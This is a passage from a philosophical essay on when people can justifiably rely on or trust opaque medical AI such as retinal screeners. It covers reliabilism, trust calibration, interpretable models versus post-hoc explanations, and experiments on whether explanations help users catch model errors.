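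The comparison makes it harder to answer Alvarado's next challenge, that features inside an artefact are indispensable to its reliability. The laws of optics explain how a microscope forms an image, but nobody has an equally good theory of how a deep neural network classifies a retina. Durán and Jongsma partly concede the point. They count transparency as an additional indicator and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency.

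Alvarado's remaining challenge concerns opacity about errors. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has complained that when deep learning fails, people can't tell whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a change in the world. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) are otherwise sympathetic to Durán but agree with Alvarado that people need some knowledge of how a system works to know what errors to expect. They want developers to supply a "construction model" that lists the main components, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Such a model falls well short of explaining each output, but the need for one means that computational reliabilism requires some transparency.

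Durán acknowledges that his list of indicators is incomplete. Indicators can conflict or become outdated, and he has no rule for weighing them. One assessor might approve a screener because it did well in trials, while another rejects it because its developers ignored what ophthalmologists know about the disease, and both could cite his theory. Durán replies that scientific judgement is always provisional. That is true, but a regulator has to approve or refuse the screener, and Durán explains what to examine but not how to reach a decision.

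### A single grave error

Humphreys came to think that reliabilism was the wrong theory for neural networks. He objected that one terrible mistake can make people lose confidence in a system, even if it hardly changes the system's success rate. For example, the first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, used guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. About 37 seconds after launch, the new rocket's horizontal speed became too large a number for the space the software had to store it, and the rocket went off course and destroyed itself.

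*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) answers that some of these errors are random and the others occur because an indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. It recommends a different response to each kind.

| Source of the error | Example | Durán's response |
|---|---|---|
| A random fault | A calculation goes wrong once | Run the system again, and keep the old assessment unless the same error recurs |
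| An inadequate indicator, which holds only in some conditions | Face recognition fails when people wear masks | Suspend the assessment until the conditions return or developers adapt the system |
| An incorrect indicator | Facial measurements stand in for criminality | Replace the indicator once a better one is available |
| A missing indicator | An opioid-risk system flags a woman because her pets' prescriptions are in her name | Let professional debate and cross-checking override the other indicators |

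The first response, running the program again, is less useful than it seems. Many programs always give the same output for the same input, so a second run would repeat most errors, including very rare ones. A rocket that has exploded can't be relaunched, so Durán treats Ariane 5 as a case of an incorrect indicator. The other responses mostly help after someone has noticed a problem. The woman's doctors could have checked her history, but only if they had doubted the system's warning. Durán accepts that his conditions probably won't cover every case, and he suspects that Humphreys expects more certainty than any theory can provide.

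Durán is right that a grave error need not discredit a system. The eye clinic knows in advance that its screener will miss about nine patients in 1,000, so finding one missed patient shouldn't change its estimate of the error rate. The Ariane failure was different because it revealed a condition, high horizontal speed, under which the software would fail every time. This suggests that people should ask whether an error is consistent with the known error rate or reveals an untested condition. The error's severity is a separate matter that affects how low the error rate needs to be.

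### The range over which a system is reliable

A success rate depends on which cases are counted. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that reliabilists have chosen the wrong set. They usually count every case in which someone could use the process. By that standard almost no image classifier is reliable, because most possible images are meaningless static. Limiting the count to realistic images doesn't solve the problem, because one classifier that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions misidentified them in 97% of possible poses and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough.

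Buijsman thinks it would be absurd to conclude that nobody can ever justifiably believe such a system. He considers several ways of choosing a smaller set of cases:

- Reliabilists could define the process more narrowly, separating cases wherever the success rate differs. But adding two numbers gives the right answer to 2 × 2, so "adding in order to multiply 2 by 2" would count as a perfectly reliable process. Taken far enough, this approach makes every true belief justified and every false one unjustified.
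- They could count only normal circumstances. But the training data may leave out many normal cases, and designers may be wrong about where their system works. Gender classifiers were about 99% accurate for white men and only 65% accurate for the group they served worst, although the faces in both groups were normal.

Buijsman himself proposes counting cases that resemble the one in question in both their inputs and the content of the belief. If a system reports a hammer, the relevant cases are those in which it reports a hammer and those in which it should have. He suggests comparing inputs with a measure of distance. One such measure takes the difference between two cases on each feature, divides it by how much that feature typically varies, and adds up the results. Without the division, a small difference in income could outweigh a large difference in age because incomes are bigger numbers.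 He also requires that the system's success in these cases not be an accident.

On this proposal, one person could be justified in believing a gender classifier's output while another using the same classifier was not, because they had shown it different faces. This seems right, and it means that a patient can learn little from a screener's overall accuracy if the screener works much less well for people like them. But Buijsman says only that the range of similar cases should be reasonably large without being too large. Cases can be similar in the patient's age, the patient's ethnicity or the type of camera used, and each comparison may give a different success rate. Buijsman also leaves for later work the question of what makes success non-accidental, which Durán's indicators were roughly meant to answer.

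### The user and the system together

Goldman's theory is about how people form beliefs, and a person who reads an output still has to interpret it. Schmidt and Blatt therefore argue that the user and the system together must be reliable. They describe a robot that helps police search a building for radioactive material. Its screen might show "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The robot also draws a map of radiation, but the map covers only solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this could believe that a contaminated laboratory was safe, even though the map was working as designed.

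Suppose an eye clinic's screening software returns a negative result for a blurred photograph. A nurse who knows that the software is bad at recognising poor photographs will take another one, while a nurse who doesn't know this will send the patient home. The first nurse will end up with fewer false beliefs even though both use the same software, so a trial of the software alone doesn't establish how reliable the clinic is.

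### How reliable is reliable enough

"Most of the time" could mean 51%, which would be far too low for medicine. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. They borrow an example in which someone remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays and decides to wait until then to deposit a cheque. Most people would say that this person knows the bank will be open if a delay would mean only a small fine, but that they ought to check if a delay would be disastrous. Some philosophers reply that the stakes affect only what the person should do, not what they know. The clinic doesn't have to settle that dispute, because it needs a threshold for sending patients home either way.

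Schmidt and Blatt don't give a figure, but we can calculate one by comparing expected harms. If missing a case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and *p* is the risk that a patient is ill despite a negative result, then the expected harm is 50*p* for sending the patient home and 1 − *p* for referring them. Sending them home is better only if 50*p* is less than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be below 1/51, or about 2%.

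Now take a screener with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and use it on two groups of 1,000 patients.

| Share of patients who are ill | Ill but cleared | Healthy and cleared | Risk after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
| 30% | 30 | 630 | 4.5% |

The clinic can send patients home after a negative result in the first group but not in the second, even though the screener and its error rates are the same. A negative result no longer justifies sending patients home when about 15% of the group is ill.

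A clinic can also be right to act on a positive result without being justified in believing it. In the first group, the screener flags 140 people, of whom only 45 are ill. Each person flagged is probably healthy, but the clinic should still refer them all, because a 32% risk is far above 2%.

In the AEYE-DS trial, nine of the 810 patients cleared would have been ill, a risk of 1.1%, which is below the 2% threshold. At the bottom of the trial's confidence interval for sensitivity, the risk would be about 2.6%, which is above it. The threshold assumes that a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If it were only ten times as bad, the threshold would be about 9%, and the clinic could send home everyone with a negative result in both groups in the table. Accuracy tests can't determine which ratio is right, because that depends on how people weigh a patient's sight against unnecessary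 appointments.

### Depending on certifiers

Few patients or nurses could do these calculations, and fewer still could check the trials behind them. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that users and the people a system affects usually have to depend on certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards. They criticise Durán and Formanek for discussing expert knowledge mainly as something individuals have. Non-experts find it hard to tell which individual experts to believe, and an established institution makes the choice easier. Since the user is part of the process, certification should also cover users' training.

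The argument from reliability shows how patients can rely on software without understanding it, but they then have to trust the people who tested it. Durán and Pozzi describe a view on which trust in AI is really trust in its designers and developers. The same reasoning applies to certifiers, who make commitments to the public. A patient could justifiably feel betrayed by a certifier who approved a screener without reading the trial.

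People already depend on strangers this way whenever they board a plane, so the need for trust doesn't refute Durán's theory. But it makes the certifier's independence part of the evidence. Most of the AEYE-DS authors worked for the screener's maker, which doesn't make the results wrong but is a good reason for someone else to examine the data. Schmidt and Blatt think people in liberal democracies can usually trust certifiers, because free speech allows critics to expose misconduct. But critics can do this only if they can see enough of the evidence to notice a certifier's mistakes.

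## The view that trust is earned through use

On the view that people should come to trust a system by using it, a nurse's year of daily experience with a retinal screener is a good reason to rely on it, and in some ways a better one than the published trial. Few nurses could check the trial, but daily use gives a nurse her own evidence. She may know, for example, that the screener works less well on photographs from the clinic's older camera, and she may have learned to retake them.

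### What users know about local cases

A trial's results are averages for the people who took part in it. In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) consider a 58-year-old with type 2 diabetes whom IDx-DR has cleared. The regulator has authorised the system, the hospital has bought it, and the trial results are public. But the trial's researchers recruited extra participants who were more likely to have the disease, and this patient's photograph barely meets the system's quality standard. The doctor knows how IDx-DR performed in the trial, but not whether to rely on its result for this patient.

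Hanhart and Zohar conclude that no population statistic can settle an individual patient's case. But their reasoning would also rule out a doctor's experience, since all evidence about how well a test works comes from other cases. Their example does show that a trial's average may come from cases too different from the patient's. The test's results on photographs of similar quality from the same clinic would be a better guide, and the clinic's staff are the people who see those photographs.

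Suppose an AI screener gives the correct result for 90% of a clinic's photographs (the figures here are invented). It is correct for 98% of the sharp photographs, which make up 80% of the total, but for only 58% of the blurred ones. A nurse who can recognise a blurred photograph can retake it and accept the results for the sharp ones. The results she accepts will be 98% accurate, compared with the system's average of 90%.

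Users sometimes notice things that nobody has thought to measure. Researchers could publish separate figures for sharp and blurred photographs, but only if they had recorded sharpness. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) quotes a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable when computerised controls took those signs away.

Reliability is also wasted if nobody acts on the results. The screener in the earlier example detected 114 of the 123 patients with the disease, but if staff ignored half of its warnings, only 57 of those patients would reach a specialist. The clinic would do better with a simpler screener that detected only 85% of cases if staff acted on every warning, because about 105 patients would then reach a specialist. This is a reason to want staff to trust a good screener, but it doesn't show that their trust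 is deserved, because a persuasive salesman could also get them to act on every warning.

### Lee and See's model

The engineers John Lee and Katrina See reviewed decades of research on pilots, drivers and plant operators to explain when people trust machines and when they should. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition is less demanding than the philosophers' because it doesn't require that betrayal be possible. They treat reliance as a behaviour that trust encourages but doesn't fully determine, since a pilot may trust an autopilot and still not have time to switch it on.

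Trust in their model depends on three kinds of information:

- Performance is what the system does, including how often it has worked. The nurse might ask how many of the screener's referrals the eye specialist has confirmed.
- Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. She might ask whether the screener looks for newly grown blood vessels as well as red lesions.
- Purpose is why the designers built the system. She might ask whether they meant it for patients like hers.

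People infer one basis for trust from another, as when a good record leads them to assume that the method is sound. Trust that rests on only one basis tends to be fragile. People usually learn that a friend is dependable before they develop faith in that friend, but trust in a machine can develop in the opposite order. A new machine has no local record, so its users may begin with faith in its stated purpose and learn about its performance later.

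Experience then changes their trust, though not all at once. Lee and Neville Moray studied operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant and found that trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually after a repair. A simple equation describes this kind of change. If *T* is a person's current trust and *T*\* is the level that the system's present performance would eventually produce, then

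d*T*/d*t* = (*T*\* − *T*)/*τ*

where *τ* measures how slowly the person adjusts. Suppose a nurse's trust is 80 on a scale of 100, a fault reduces *T*\* to 40, and *τ* is five days. After five days her trust will have fallen only to about 55, so she will have trusted the screener too much for most of a week. Lee and See report that a time-series model of this general type accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in operators' reliance.

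The aim is calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. Lee and See add two requirements, which trust can fail to meet even when it matches capability overall. Good resolution means that large differences in capability produce correspondingly large differences in trust. Good specificity means that trust depends on which function the system is performing and when. A nurse using DAIRET, for example, should trust it to decide whom to refer but not to find early disease.

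This model is still in use. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied the model's three kinds of information to a program that summarises text for intelligence analysts. But researchers haven't agreed on what counts as the right amount of trust, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023).

### Misuse and disuse

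When people trust a system beyond its capabilities, they are likely to misuse it, which means relying on it where it doesn't work. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and failed to take over as it crashed the plane. Similarly, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground.

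Disuse is likely when people trust a system less than its capabilities warrant. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Disuse is hard to correct because people who don't use a system learn little about it. An operator who has switched a pump to manual control can't see whether the automatic controller has improved. Misuse also limits what people learn, since those who trust a system check it less often and may miss its faults.

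These effects make trust depend partly on luck. Suppose two nurses start using the same screener, and it makes an obvious mistake on one nurse's first morning. She stops using it, while her colleague continues and grows more confident in it. After a year they trust the screener to very different degrees, although its error rate was the same for both. Lee and See report research in which a system's poor early record continued to reduce trust after the system improved.

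A small unpredictable error can damage trust more than a large constant one, and operators will use a faulty machine if they know about the fault beforehand. This is reasonable, because users can correct for a constant error, such as scales that always read two kilograms too high. It also supports the argument from local knowledge, since users who have learned a system's regular faults can work around them. Experiments on how often users' trust follows reliability have had mixed results.

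### Accounts on which people can trust AI

Lee and See readily apply the word "trust" to machines. Philosophers who want to do the same have to explain what trust adds to reliance when a machine has no feelings and makes no promises.

Andrea Ferrario and his colleagues define trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. A doctor who checks every result from an AI screening tool relies on it but doesn't yet trust it. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Ferrario and Loi describe an ideal case, "paradigmatic" trust, in which the doctor checks less because she justifiably believes the system is trustworthy. A doctor who stops checking because she is tired doesn't meet this standard, even if the system is excellent.

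This account fits the idea that trust is earned, but it raises a problem. The doctor learns about the system by checking it, so once she trusts it and stops checking, she no longer collects the evidence that justified her trust. If the system later gets worse, she may not notice. Ferrario and Loi accept that complete trust can be undesirable. They argue that to trust a doctor who uses AI, patients must first trust the doctor not to trust the AI completely.

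Philip Nickel's account gives trust more moral content. As Durán and Pozzi summarise it, to trust an AI system is to grant it discretion, for example by letting it settle a question the doctor would otherwise have answered. The doctor expects the screener to find retinopathy in the sense that it ought to, because that is what it is for. Its designers, not the software, are obliged to meet this expectation. Nickel can therefore explain why a company owes doctors something when it invites them to hand over part of their judgement. This is harder to explain if trust is only a lack of monitoring.

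Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional machines*, go further, arguing that AI systems carry intentions because their makers' intentions are built into them. They propose judging a system by its reliability, its competence and these intentions. Intentions could matter even when two screening systems are equally accurate, since one maker might have set the referral threshold to protect patients' sight and another to save an insurer money. But a medicine also embodies its maker's intentions, and few people would say a tablet deserves trust the way a friend does. The intentions give patients a reason to trust or distrust the maker, but it isn't clear that the software is a separate object of trust.

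### The case for saying "reliance" instead

Joshua Hatherley holds that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. In his view, trusting someone obliges them to do what they are trusted to do, and software can't have obligations. It also has no goodwill towards patients, and blaming it for a misdiagnosis would make no sense.

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) reaches the same conclusion by comparing theories of trust that require goodwill or an obligation with rational theories, which treat trust as a prediction that someone will perform. All of these theories require confidence, a belief in the trusted party's competence, and vulnerability. People can have all three towards a self-driving car, so AI satisfies the rational theories. Ryan argues that the rational theories describe reliance rather than trust, because they leave out motives and the possibility of betrayal.

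Ryan criticises the European Commission's expert group on AI, which said in 2019 that the technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. He fears that such language diverts responsibility from those who develop and use AI. The risk is real, but we can avoid it without giving up the word "trust". Nickel, for example, speaks of trusting AI and still assigns the obligations to designers.

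Mainz, in *Medical AI*, makes three objections to Hatherley. The first is that at least one theory of trust between agents implies that medical AI can be trustworthy. The second is that, even if that theory is wrong, people mostly care whether medical AI is reliable. The third is that trust doesn't by itself create obligations for the person trusted. This last objection is persuasive in the case of doctors. A doctor owes the same careful treatment to patients who distrust her as to those who trust her, so the obligation must come from something else, such as her profession. The objection weakens one of Hatherley's arguments, but it doesn't show that software has goodwill or is answerable for its mistakes.

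Another response is that people who say they trust an AI tool mean they trust the people behind it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* calls talk of trusting a tool a metaphor for trusting its designers or users. Hanhart and Zohar's longer list includes the developer who chose the training data, the regulator that licensed the device and the hospital that bought it. All of them can make commitments and break them. But Hanhart and Zohar warn that a doctor may have every reason to trust these parties and still lack a good reason to rely on the result for a particular patient.

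Organisations can't obtain this trust just by asking for it. *Before and beyond trust* gives the example of care.data, an English scheme to pool patients' medical records. An appeal for trust can make people withdraw if they doubt they have good reasons to trust, because they don't want to depend on someone who may not be trustworthy.

Much of this dispute is about which relationships deserve the word "trust". Hatherley and Ryan are right that a screener can't betray anyone in the way a friend can, and Ferrario is also right that people who stop checking a system have changed their attitude to it in an important way. *Beyond the algorithm* describes a compromise from Ramón Alvarado, who thinks that if people should trust AI at all, they should trust it only as a source of information. He leaves open whether it deserves even that, which depends on evidence about the system.

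### Conditions for relying on a particular answer

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, look for some of that evidence in the interaction between user and system. They ask what a system must provide, at the moment of use, to give the user adequate grounds for relying on a particular output. Suppose two lawyers accept the same correct answer from a chatbot, one because she has checked its sources and the other because it sounded confident. Only the first has good grounds, but a study that recorded only whether users accepted correct answers would score them equally.

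Karnatak and colleagues propose three conditions, in addition to accuracy:

- Epistemic humility means that the system signals its limits and tells the user what to do about them. A general disclaimer isn't enough. The warning should also survive further questions, so that a chatbot doesn't drop it when the user presses for a firm answer.
- Epistemic access means that the user can see which evidence supports a claim, find out why the system selected it, and challenge the output.
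- Resistance to epistemic injustice means that the system doesn't discount the knowledge and experience of its users or of the people its outputs affect.

Karnatak and colleagues set a high standard by requiring all three conditions. The standard is mainly for generative AI, which produces open-ended text, but they say it can also cover classifiers whose results people treat as authoritative. A retinal screener that returned only "refer" or "don't refer" would fail the access condition, however well it had done in trials. London would reply that the trials are adequate grounds for accepting the screener, and his reply is strong for a narrow task with a known error rate. It is weaker for a chatbot, which may be accurate on one question and wrong on a similar one without any change in tone.

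The humility condition also needs testing. A warning helps only if it tends to appear when the output is likely to be wrong. RetinaLyze's warning about poor photographs did not appear when it was needed, and a nurse who saw no warning in a single session could not have known this.

### Whether experience adds to the evidence

Whether a user's own experience provides evidence that formal tests lack depends little on how we use the word "trust". Ferrario and Loi suggest that a doctor could gain such evidence by comparing an AI system's diagnoses with the ones she would have made without it. If this comparison is a reliable way of judging the system, her beliefs about it will be justified.

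But the comparison measures agreement, which can differ from accuracy. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of patients and an AI system about 95%, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no diagnosis, the two will agree about 86% of the time. A doctor who assumes she is right whenever they disagree will conclude that the system is 86% accurate, and therefore worse than she is, but it will be right in about two-thirds of their disagreements. If the system made exactly the same mistakes as the doctor, they would always agree, and she would conclude that it is always right.

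She can avoid this error if she has an independent way to find out who was right. Hanhart and Zohar discuss a study by Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues, who observed radiologists using AI in three departments of a hospital. The radiologists in only one department worked out how the system's findings related to their own. In the other two, they accepted its results without scrutiny or dismissed them. Hanhart and Zohar attribute the difference to what the radiologists could check. With a chest CT scan, they could look at neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images, whereas a single X-ray of a hand gave them almost nothing to examine.

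The eye clinic has a similar problem, because it learns about only some of its screener's mistakes. The specialist sees the patients the screener flags, so the nurse may hear about its 76 false alarms. Nobody examines the 810 patients who go home, and the nine missed cases among them may go undiscovered until their sight gets worse, perhaps years later at another hospital. A year's experience could therefore convince the nurse that the screener is too cautious, even though the missed cases are its most serious mistakes.

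Hanhart and Zohar even say that clinical experience can't show whether an output is reliable for a given patient. They think doctors need to learn how the system was trained and where it is known to fail, much as they learn a drug's contraindications. This underrates the nurse, who may discover that the old camera causes trouble before the problem appears in any manual. Experience is good evidence about frequent, visible faults, but poor evidence about rare faults and those whose consequences appear elsewhere.

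Clinics can make experience more informative. Hanhart and Zohar recommend that trainees record their own reading before they see the system's, and that a supervisor settle any disagreements. This probably need not reduce accuracy. In a randomised comparison they cite, clinicians did about equally well whether a language model gave its assessment before or after their own, although the cases were written descriptions, not images. Hanhart and Zohar also want staff to examine cases in which the doctor and the system agree, since nobody would otherwise have a reason to look at them again.

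A clinic could also send a random sample of the patients it has cleared to the specialist. If it sent one in ten of the 810, it would expect to find about one of the nine missed cases, and it would have nearly a 40% chance of finding none. To estimate the miss rate, it would have to check far more patients or combine its records with those of other clinics. Its experience would then amount to a formal test, much like the audits London asks for. Even with a very good audit, the clinic would still depend on the nurse to notice that a patient had blinked during the photograph.

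## The view that users must be able to understand the system

A nurse who has used a retinal screener for a year may know that it does badly on blurred photographs, but she can't tell why it cleared the patient in front of her. Some critics of opaque AI think she needs to know why, and that neither her experience nor a published trial can substitute for that understanding.

An explanation might serve any of three purposes. It might help a user notice that one result is wrong, as when a nurse sees that RetinaLyze has circled a speck of dust instead of a lesion. It might help a developer find a fault that affects many results. It might also give a patient or prisoner a reason for a decision, which they may be owed even if it prevents no mistakes. Researchers can test whether explanations help users and developers find errors.

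### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The best-known argument for understandable systems is from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that people should build interpretable models instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. Designers make a model interpretable by restricting its form, and the right restriction depends on the subject. A limit on the number of features makes sense for a table of patients' measurements, but not for the pixels of a photograph.

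Many researchers assume that such restrictions cost accuracy. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for structured data, which consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, and its maker keeps the formula secret. An algorithm called CORELS produced the following model from data from Broward County, Florida:

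1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list and COMPAS had similar error rates. The list looks like a rule of thumb, but CORELS found it by searching for the rule list that minimises

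(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules)

where *λ* is the price of an extra rule. If *λ* is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when the rule removes at least ten errors per 1,000 cases.

Short models have practical advantages too. A judge can see that this list ignores how serious the current crime is, and can allow for that. COMPAS ignores it as well, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Short forms are also less likely to contain typing errors. If clerks enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of three-item forms.

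COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, and Rudin says it would be interpretable if its maker published it. Matching its accuracy therefore doesn't show that a simple model can match a neural network. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is better evidence that one can. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, but interpretable models predicted defaults equally well. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team gained more by correcting mistakes in the data that they noticed when reading the models.

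Rudin offers a theoretical reason why a simple model might often be about as accurate as a complex one. Suppose one model classifies 850 of 1,000 patients correctly and another 845. A difference of five patients is too small to show which model is better. Rudin calls the collection of nearly equally good models a "Rashomon set" and argues that a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. Her argument is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't prove that one exists for every problem.

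The eye clinic's data are images, the kind of data on which opaque networks have their clearest advantage. For images, Rudin proposes a network that learns typical parts of its training images, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and classifies a new bird by how closely its parts resemble them. The resemblances determine the result, so they explain it accurately. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones her colleagues derived them from. A retinal version might match a red spot to a lesion in a training photograph. A nurse could judge whether the two spots looked alike to her, but she couldn't follow the measure of likeness the network had learned.

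Rudin suggests a rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs as well. London could accept this rule, but the case is harder when the interpretable model makes more mistakes than the opaque one.

### Whether clinicians do better with a system they understand

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that patients may sometimes do better with an interpretable system, even if it is less accurate. One reason is that doctors may refuse to use an opaque one. They cite research finding that people are more likely to reject an algorithm's good advice when the algorithm seems opaque. Even if this is a prejudice, it gives designers a reason to build systems that doctors will accept.

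Doctors may also be justified in preferring software they can understand. In one study, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then judge themselves. One said the software didn't have to be very accurate. For that purpose, knowing why it marked an area could be more useful than slightly better accuracy.

How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on how well doctors can tell the system's mistakes from its correct results. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its mistakes that doctors correct, and *w* the share of its correct results that they wrongly overrule. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the accuracy of the final decisions is

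*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose doctors can either accept every result from an opaque system that is 95% accurate or review the results of an interpretable system that is 90% accurate. If they never overrule the interpretable system's correct results, they must correct more than half of its mistakes to exceed 95% accuracy. If they wrongly overrule 2% of its correct results, they must correct more than two-thirds of its mistakes. If they wrongly overrule 6%, they can't reach 95% even by correcting every mistake.

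Hatherley and colleagues don't claim that doctors generally meet this standard. They say that it will often be uncertain beforehand which system would help patients more, and they object to a blanket preference for accuracy. Their position is reasonable, and the trials of patients' outcomes that London demands would settle which system is better in each case. But their position makes the value of interpretability depend on evidence about how doctors use it.

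### Explanations that only approximate the system

A hospital might try to avoid the choice by keeping its accurate opaque system and adding post-hoc explanations. Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong about some cases, because if a simple explanation reproduced everything the system did, people could use it instead of the system. If the explanations agree with the system 90% of the time, users won't know which 10% to ignore.

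This objection isn't strong by itself, since people reasonably use screeners that are sometimes wrong and could use explanations the same way. Rudin's better point is that two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses race can approximate the scores of a system that doesn't.

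Heatmaps colour the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, but they don't show how the network used those parts. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produced essentially the same heatmap for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that explanation methods give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the system works. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that a simple story can make doctors overconfident. They would prefer regulators to ask for well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues made a similar criticism that year in a paper whose title called current explanation methods in health care a "false hope". Ghassemi also co-wrote a recent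 paper on the subject, which has nearly 50 authors. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues propose that experts certify how well a system performs instead of trying to explain its outputs afterwards.

Babic and colleagues acknowledge that none of this counts against interpretable models. They recommend an interpretable model for deciding who gets a scarce dialysis machine, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires known rules. They would choose the more accurate black box for detecting abnormal heart rhythms. They also think Rudin's remedy would have a serious drawback for images and genetic data, where it would mean giving up deep learning. The networks that compare parts of images may make this less of a problem, but a hospital would have to test this for its own task.

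### The regress of explanations

Durán and Jongsma's point that explaining tools are often opaque themselves leads to a more general objection. If a doctor believes a result because an explaining tool shows how the system reached it, she needs a reason to believe the tool. A second tool could explain the first, but it would need its own justification, and so on without end. Hatherley and colleagues concede that it may be unclear how an explaining method works and why anyone should accept its output. The doctor could stop the regress by testing the tool against cases with known answers, but she would then be relying on tested performance, which she could have done with the original system.

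Neither this objection nor the one about approximation applies to interpretable models, because the rules people read are the rules that produced the result, so nobody needs a second tool. This seems to me the strongest reply available to Rudin's side, but reading a model shows only how it reached a result, not whether the result is true. In the pneumonia study, people could read the weight that logistic regression gave to asthma, but they recognised it as dangerous only because they knew something about asthma.

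Interpretable models are also harder to read than they look. *No silver bullet* argues that the explanations people read off them can be full of irrelevant conditions. For example, someone working down the CORELS list for a 22-year-old woman with five previous offences would note her sex, age and offences before reaching the third rule, and might cite all of them. But the list predicts an arrest for everyone with more than three offences, so her age and sex make no difference. Programs can efficiently compute the shortest sufficient explanation for lists like this one, but few judges would think to ask for it.

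The regress supports testing less clearly than Durán might hope, since his own chain of justification has no clear end either. A doctor who relies on a trial has to trust its methods, just as one who relies on a readable rule has to trust her knowledge of the disease.

### Experiments on whether users catch mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. In the first, 1,250 people estimated what apartments in New York had sold for. Most of them had help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some could see how much the model added for each feature, and others saw only its prediction. The predictions in the main comparisons were identical, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

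People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. They didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better if they had. The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overestimated the price. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole country, had the same result.

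The later experiments suggest why. When participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, those who saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments had. When the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The participants were members of the public who were paid a small fee to price apartments, and the clearest result concerns one invented apartment. But a busy nurse could plausibly be distracted in the same way, and a warning that a photograph is unusual might help her more than a list of weights.

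*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Without AI, they were 73% accurate. Each then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw explanations.

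| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may have had no effect or may have removed more than half of the harm. The study gives a regulator no good reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard, though it doesn't show that they are useless.

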